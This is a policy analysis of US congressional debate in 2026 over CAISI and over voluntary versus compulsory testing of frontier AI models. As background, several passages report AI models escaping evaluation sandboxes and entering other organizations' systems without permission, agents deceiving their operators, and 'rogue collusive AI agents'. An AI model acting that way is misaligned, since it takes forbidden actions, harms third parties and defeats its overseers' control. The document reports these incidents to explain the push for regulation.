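CAISI still had its agreements with five developers, its unclassified tests and its taskforce of experts from other agencies. Axios reported in June that Chris Fall, then its director, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick handled the politics. This is useful work, and the officials making decisions about Anthropic presumably needed someone to explain the technology, but CAISI had only an advisory role in those decisions.

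When the government became serious about frontier models, the National Security Agency got the leading role. The hopeful theory would have predicted a bigger role for CAISI, the office with the most experience of testing them. But judging how well a model can hack is natural work for the NSA, which employs many hackers with security clearances, and the choice might have been the same if CAISI had been ten times larger.

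Some lawmakers still want to give CAISI more to do. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct it to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The signatories asked the government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

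### Cantwell's change of position

Cantwell is a useful test of the two theories because she had worked on voluntary testing for years. Her framework of 7 October, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), has a much tougher approach than her February bill:

| | February bill | October framework |
|---|---|---|
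| NIST's standards | Voluntary | Enforceable |
| Testing | When a developer volunteers | Continuous, by government and independent experts |
| Before release | No conditions | An independent audit must confirm that the model meets the standards |
| Penalties | None | Undecided |

In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal. The aide said national security experts might test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including unsafe cases of AI systems improving themselves without human instruction.

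The parts of Cantwell's approach that stayed the same give the hopeful theory some support. She still wants NIST to write the standards, and the committee's Democrats say she has promoted many of the framework's principles for years. She had also spent two years thinking about how NIST should test AI models, which gave her a head start when she decided to make the tests compulsory.

But her years of work on testing do not explain why she changed her mind between February and October, since CAISI had already been testing models for well over a year by February. Roll Call says she changed her mind after safety concerns in the industry had "increased radically in recent months". Her framework also covers autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments, and companies had been disclosing such escapes throughout the summer.

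Politics may have contributed too. In 2024 Cantwell needed some Republican votes to get her bill through the full Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes. In October 2026 she was in the minority, had no part in the AI bill that Majority Leader John Thune was writing, and could propose what she liked. A framework without legislative text also commits her to less than a bill would. The Democrats will control Congress from January, so she may soon have to decide how much of the framework to push for.

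Like Cantwell, Schiff changed his approach. After his voluntary coordination bill in July, he announced a licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

### How the three binding bills use the center

Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ over who would do the testing:

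| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Trahan | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff |
| Who tests | Private verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verification organizations |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards, but government may block a model | Model must meet government standards, and government may block it | Government must approve the model first |

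The SAFE AI Act would expand the existing center's powers the most. CAISI has never been able to demand a model from a company, but under the act it could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would make less use of CAISI's practical experience, because both would leave the testing to private organizations. The government would still need people who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and CAISI's staff are obvious candidates. But the center could have been almost as well prepared for that role if it had spent its first three years writing guidelines for auditors.

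The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion moved. Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, called it a uniform national standard, meant to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The revised bill drops the limit on state laws. Obernolte, who has done more than any other Republican to codify CAISI, is not formally sponsoring the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

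### Capacity or alarm?

If growing capacity had caused the change, demands for binding rules should have risen as CAISI became stronger. In 2026 they rose while it was becoming weaker:

| 2026 | CAISI | Incidents and warnings | Proposals for binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House removes its new head after four days | Anthropic launches Mythos | |
| June | Administration bans it from publishing assessments | Government makes Anthropic suspend a model | Great American AI Act draft, with compulsory audits |
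| July | Director resigns | More than 1,300 AI company employees sign a statement | Original FRONTIER Act |
| August and September | No permanent director | Meta and Anthropic disclose more incidents | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their AI bill |
| October to December | Administration plans to move three senior officials to the White House | | Cantwell's framework, SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act |

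The politicians' own explanations also suggest that alarm motivated them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Neither mentioned anything CAISI had found. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and about Congress's failure to regulate social media.

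Advocates gave similar reasons. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which had helped organize the 2024 letter supporting a voluntary institute, and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and audits. The groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but said the commitments went only as far as the companies allowed.

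By then the mood in Congress had changed enough that *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called it panic. A poll that Transformer published in December found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

The stated reasons match the sequence of events, and there is little evidence to the contrary. However, politicians do not always give their real reasons, and a hacking incident is easier to publicize than benchmark scores. CAISI may also have influenced members through private briefings.

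Compulsory testing was proposed before most of the summer's disclosures, so alarm about them does not fully explain the push for it. The Congressional Research Service points to a 2025 bill that would have mandated evaluations of some models before deployment, and the Great American AI Act draft proposed compulsory audits in early June. The incidents made the idea much more popular. The House Science Committee approved the testing center without the audits in June, but six months later lawmakers were competing over how the government should be able to stop a release.

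The companies' own tests also contributed to the alarm by going wrong, which the hopeful theory does not predict. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Lawmakers learned that frontier models were dangerous partly because poorly contained evaluations let the models do damage.

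Events in 2026 also gave little support to the pessimistic theory that voluntary schemes relieve pressure for a law. Cantwell published her framework eight days after the September accord, and the SAFE and MONITOR Acts followed. The accord may have had more effect on Republican leaders and the White House, who can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the three binding bills, so the pessimists could still be right that voluntary schemes delay legislation.

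Incidents and warnings probably explain most of the timing of the binding proposals, and CAISI had some influence on their design. Lawmakers would still have demanded compulsory testing without CAISI, as Hawley and Blumenthal did when they chose the Energy Department rather than CAISI to run it. But they would have had fewer experienced people to run the tests and fewer ideas about how to do so.

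CAISI's lack of capacity would matter most after a law passed. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". Much of that time would presumably go to writing standards and hiring evaluators to work inside the companies. CAISI would start this work with about $10 million a year and no permanent director.

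## Why testing capacity advanced further in Congress than compulsion

Since 2024, congressional committees have approved five of the main bills to codify the testing office or build federal testbeds. No committee appears to have approved a bill that would require developers to submit frontier models for government testing. But none of the five had become law by early December 2026, so the bills to build testing capacity have passed only one more stage, the committee vote, than the bills to compel testing.

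The most useful compulsory bill for comparison is the one Josh Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program to carry out mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the voluntary Senate bill with Maria Cantwell, also cosponsors this one, so she evidently sees no contradiction between them.

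| Bill | Committee | Vote | Cost | Duty on companies | Enforcement | Industry backing on record | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Senate Commerce | Voice vote | No sum for the office | None | None | Broad | Senate calendar |
| TEST AI Act, 2024 version | Senate Commerce | Voice vote with 23 other bills | No set sum | None | None | None known | Reported to the Senate |
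| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, 2024 | House Science | Voice vote | $10 million for one year | None | None | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Committee approval |
| Department of Energy AI Act, 2024 | Senate Energy | Approved with 74 other bills | $12 billion over five years, removed in committee | None | None | Five hardware companies | Reported to the Senate |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, 2026 | House Science | 29 to 0 | $20 million a year for six years | None | None | None known | Committee approval |
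| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Senate Commerce | None | No official estimate | Take part in government reviews | Ban on deployment, daily fines | None known | Introduction |

People have offered at least five explanations for the difference. They are compatible, but the record supports some much better than others.

### Committees that pay for research

The House Science Committee oversees NIST and much of federal research. It has little authority over private companies, which fall mostly under the Energy and Commerce Committee. Science Committee members who worry about AI can therefore propose little beyond laboratories, studies and voluntary standards. The other bills at its June 2026 markup fit this pattern. Roll Call lists one for voluntary guidelines on federal data, one for voluntary resources for documenting AI models, and one for a voluntary programme to track AI flaws.

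That committee approved the testing center within a week of the bill's introduction. The House sent Ted Lieu's much larger package to seven committees, and it does not appear to have advanced.

This explanation works less well in the Senate, where the Commerce Committee has broad power over business and received both the Cantwell bill and the Hawley bill. The committee has also been somewhat open to binding rules. On the same day in July 2024 that it approved the Cantwell bill, it approved the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, MeriTalk reported. The version John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced would have required companies that use AI for certain important decisions to file reports with the Commerce Department or face civil penalties.

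A lack of authority was very probably not the main obstacle to compulsory testing in the Senate. If it had been, the Senate Commerce Committee, which had plenty of authority, should have treated bills to build testing capacity and bills to compel testing about equally, and it didn't.

### Low cost and no burden

The codification bills are cheap. *The Lame Duck Dozen* (MacKenzie, 2024) lists both of that year's bills among twelve bipartisan AI measures that had passed committee and would each cost less than $50 million. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which drew up the list, said the bills "should be layups". The committee approved Joe Manchin's Energy Department bill only after its $12 billion was removed, which suggests that price matters.

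But a voluntary test costs the government about as much as a compulsory one, because both need roughly the same computers and experts. A compulsory test puts a different burden on the developer, and the White House seems to have had the same trouble with that burden as Congress did. According to Roll Call, the administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews before Trump's June 2026 order and then dropped the idea. Trump postponed the signing in May because he thought the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. These decisions involved no committee or vote, so the resistance to compulsion can't have come only from congressional procedure.

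The only enacted law in Steptoe (2026), a law firm's tracker of selected AI bills, is compulsory, which fits this explanation poorly. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Ted Cruz sponsored and Trump signed in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove sexually exploitative images, whether real or faked with AI, within 48 hours if the people in them did not consent to publication.

Congress will evidently burden technology companies when it can see the victims, but until the summer of 2026, most of the harm that frontier testing is meant to prevent had not happened. Avoiding burdens on companies probably helps a bill most when its benefits are hard to picture. Even this narrower claim would be wrong if Congress passed a binding bill on frontier models as easily as it passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, without a disaster to prompt it.

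### Companies that wanted a federal tester

AI companies supported the office. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* lists Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories of the October 2024 letter asking Congress to codify it.

OpenAI probably also wanted to head off state regulation. When it signed its testing agreement in August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. That same week, California's legislature passed a bill imposing safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and the governor later vetoed it.

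Anthropic's behavior fits this explanation less well. It also endorsed the federal office, but it had told the governor that the benefits of California's bill probably outweighed the costs. None of the 2024 codification bills would have overridden state law, so passing them would not have protected a company from California's bill. At most, a company could have hoped to tell state legislators that the federal government was already handling the issue.

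The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act offered companies a real limit on state laws and also included the center and compulsory audits. Industry groups were among its opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so the limit on state laws was apparently not enough to win some companies' support.

Industry support also seems to have been neither necessary for a bill to clear committee nor sufficient to get it to the Senate floor. The TEST AI Act cleared committee without a visible campaign by companies, while the Future of AI Innovation Act had one and never reached the floor. The best evidence that industry support doesn't explain these bills' progress would be a codification bill that passed over companies' objections, but nobody has written a codification bill that companies dislike.

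### Safety for one party, competition for the other

The sponsors of the Senate bill put American leadership first in their announcements, but they describe the bill slightly differently to different audiences. In February 2026, Senator Todd Young's office said the bill would promote partnerships between government, business and academia. The announcement from the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee used nearly the same sentence but added "civil society" to the list.

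Republicans had their own practical reasons to like the office. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who joined the Senate bill in November 2024, told NOTUS that the government couldn't afford to have every agency hire its own AI experts, and that it made sense to put them in NIST. Someone with no interest in AI safety could accept this argument about efficiency.

After the bill failed in 2024, Young told Axios (2024) that he was "happy to call it something else" and would edit the text to meet anyone's concerns. He also said nobody had raised a substantive objection. But Cruz had objected to the bill at length, and the Future of Life Institute had criticized it almost clause by clause.

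The new name has not helped the bill much in the Senate, where Cruz's committee appears not to have marked up the 2026 version. This suggests that the word "safety" was not the main obstacle, since the bill would otherwise have moved faster after the Trump administration removed the word.

Mandatory bills can also appeal to both parties. Hawley and Blackburn are conservative Republicans, Blumenthal is a Democrat, and their bill is about as bipartisan as the Cantwell one. So the flexible language helps explain the House committee's unanimous vote, but not why compulsion did worse. A party-line vote on codification would refute even that first claim, but there hasn't been one.

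### No fight over states, liability or scope

In early June 2026, many House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act draft, which combined the center with compulsory audits, legal protection for the auditors and a limit on state laws. Three weeks later, Jay Obernolte brought much the same center to the Science Committee on its own, and nobody voted against it.

The extra provisions probably made some difference, particularly the one on state laws, although the two texts also differed in other ways and some of the draft's critics weren't on the committee. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike a similar provision from the budget bill, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*.

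The center bill also avoids an argument over scope by letting the director define a frontier system. Leaving the definition to the director would be harder in a compulsory bill, because companies would want to know before it passed whether it covered them.

Members can bring their own disputes to a bill that lacks one, as Cruz did in 2024 with his list of 13 forbidden ideas. He also offered an amendment that would have replaced the Cantwell bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order, the earlier AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. Axios reported that no other senator supported the amendment.

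This is the best supported of the five explanations, because in committee the center on its own did not attract the same opponents as the package. The explanation has not been tested on the House floor, where far more members could attach other measures.

### The year-end attempt of 2024

Easy approval in committee was a poor predictor of what happened next. Congressional leaders were considering an AI package for the weeks after the 2024 election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024). Chuck Schumer and Speaker Mike Johnson negotiated over the package. In early November, Axios (2024) listed the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Department of Energy AI Act among the research bills that lawmakers hoped to pass.

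The sponsors were optimistic. Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of his bill would move, perhaps in the defense bill. Lieu thought it had a reasonable chance. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on their AI task force, was less hopeful because he thought Republicans would avoid anything that might cost money or look like regulation.

By custom, negotiators add a measure on another subject to the defense bill only if the leaders of the committees responsible for that measure agree. This gives a committee's senior minority member something close to a veto, and Cruz held that position on Senate Commerce. Axios reported in December that he and a few other Senate Republicans had kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation. Cruz said he saw the bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. Schumer said that Senate Republicans had walked away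 after the election. By then they had less reason to compromise, since they were about to control the Senate and the White House.

The armed services committees released the final text of the defense bill on 7 December. Many AI bills were missing from it, according to K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The firm had expected the defense bill to be their last chance in that Congress. *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2024) notes that the AI provisions included in the bill gave defense agencies tasks such as pilot programmes and did little to regulate AI.

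The Future of AI Innovation Act went onto the U.S. Senate calendar on 18 December, almost five months after the committee had approved it. Congress passed the defense bill the same day, so the Act could no longer be attached to it. Filing the Act sooner might not have changed the outcome.

### The defense bills of 2025 and 2026

The sponsors of the codification bills appear not to have tried to advance them in 2025. Young had promised to reintroduce his bill that year, but he and Cantwell waited until February 2026, and Obernolte did not introduce a successor to his 2024 bill that year either. Only the TEST AI Act was pending, and there is no sign that anyone attached it to another bill.

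Congress fought that year over state AI laws. According to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add a limit on these laws to the defense bill, although neither chamber's version contained one. Negotiators refused to include it despite Trump's support, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) called this the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI policy.

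The same defense law did create some testing capacity. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, including one that requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. Another sets up a committee of senior officials to make policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks. Lawfare describes a section that directs the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for common uses of AI. Congress has thus enacted testing, at least for AI that the military and intelligence agencies use, but it has not created a permanent office to examine models before companies sell them to everyone else.

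The House considered about 300 amendments to the 2026 defense bill, and none of those listed in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* would codify the testing center. Obernolte's two amendments dealt with moving military supplies between road and rail and with parts for turbojets.

Timing may be part of the reason, since at least one member was still revising an amendment on 26 June, the day after the Science Committee approved the center. The list also includes only amendments cleared for the floor, so it wouldn't show an attempt that failed earlier.

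The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defense bill in October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In mid-November, some Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel, according to Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026). There is no sign that either version includes the center, but Scalise's attempt shows that lawmakers try to add provisions late. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican who cosponsored the 2024 codification bill, now chairs the Senate committee that writes the defense bill.

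Cruz is still the more important figure, because he chairs the committee responsible for the center. In the spring of 2026 he told Raw Story, in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that he was working out which AI measures would do the most good and still have enough support to pass. His priority was overriding state laws. A popular measure like the center could help an unpopular one pass, which gives Cruz a reason to hold the center for a larger package. This is only a guess about his motives, but Obernolte's June draft combined the center with an override of state laws.

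### Did the office's existence make a law less urgent?

In 2024 the case for codifying the institute quickly rested largely on Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order, because many people expected repeal to end the institute. Trump repealed the order, but the office survived. Supporters of a codification bill had lost their best argument for urgency, and more than a year passed before anyone reintroduced one.

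The National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, has had a similar history. It has existed as a pilot since 2024, and committees keep approving bills to make it permanent. The House Science Committee approved one again in June 2026 by a vote of 29 to 0.

CAISI also has no statute that could expire, so it will stay open even if Congress does nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, by contrast, expires in December 2026, and without an extension, a programme that many companies use will lose its legal protections. The House defense bill would extend the act through 2035, and the Chamber of Commerce cited the 2026 expiry when it urged Congress to keep that section.

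I doubt the bills failed mainly because the office already existed. The sponsors tried hard in 2024, and Republican objections stopped them. The TEST AI Act and the Department of Energy AI Act proposed much that did not yet exist, and they failed too. After the White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 and restricted its publications in June, the office was clearly not safe without a law. Its existence probably explains why 2025 was quiet better than it explains the defeats before and after that year.

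### Sceptics on both sides

Cruz thought the institute would lead to regulation, and he could cite Cantwell's October 2026 framework for enforceable standards as evidence. But her bill to codify the voluntary institute never became law, so codification can't have led her to propose the framework.

Other critics worried that Congress would codify the office and do nothing more. Foster told NOTUS that without more money, codification was "just noise". When Trump signed his voluntary order in June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said voluntary reviews were not enough, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make the order's protections mandatory. Hawley welcomed the order as a safety measure and said he "would go farther".

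Most of those who wanted a stronger bill, including Carson's and Steinhauser's groups, supported codification anyway, but Cruz was prepared to block the Senate bill. The sponsors therefore had to bargain with those who thought the bill too strong, which is probably why it lost its safety provisions and gained no duties for companies.
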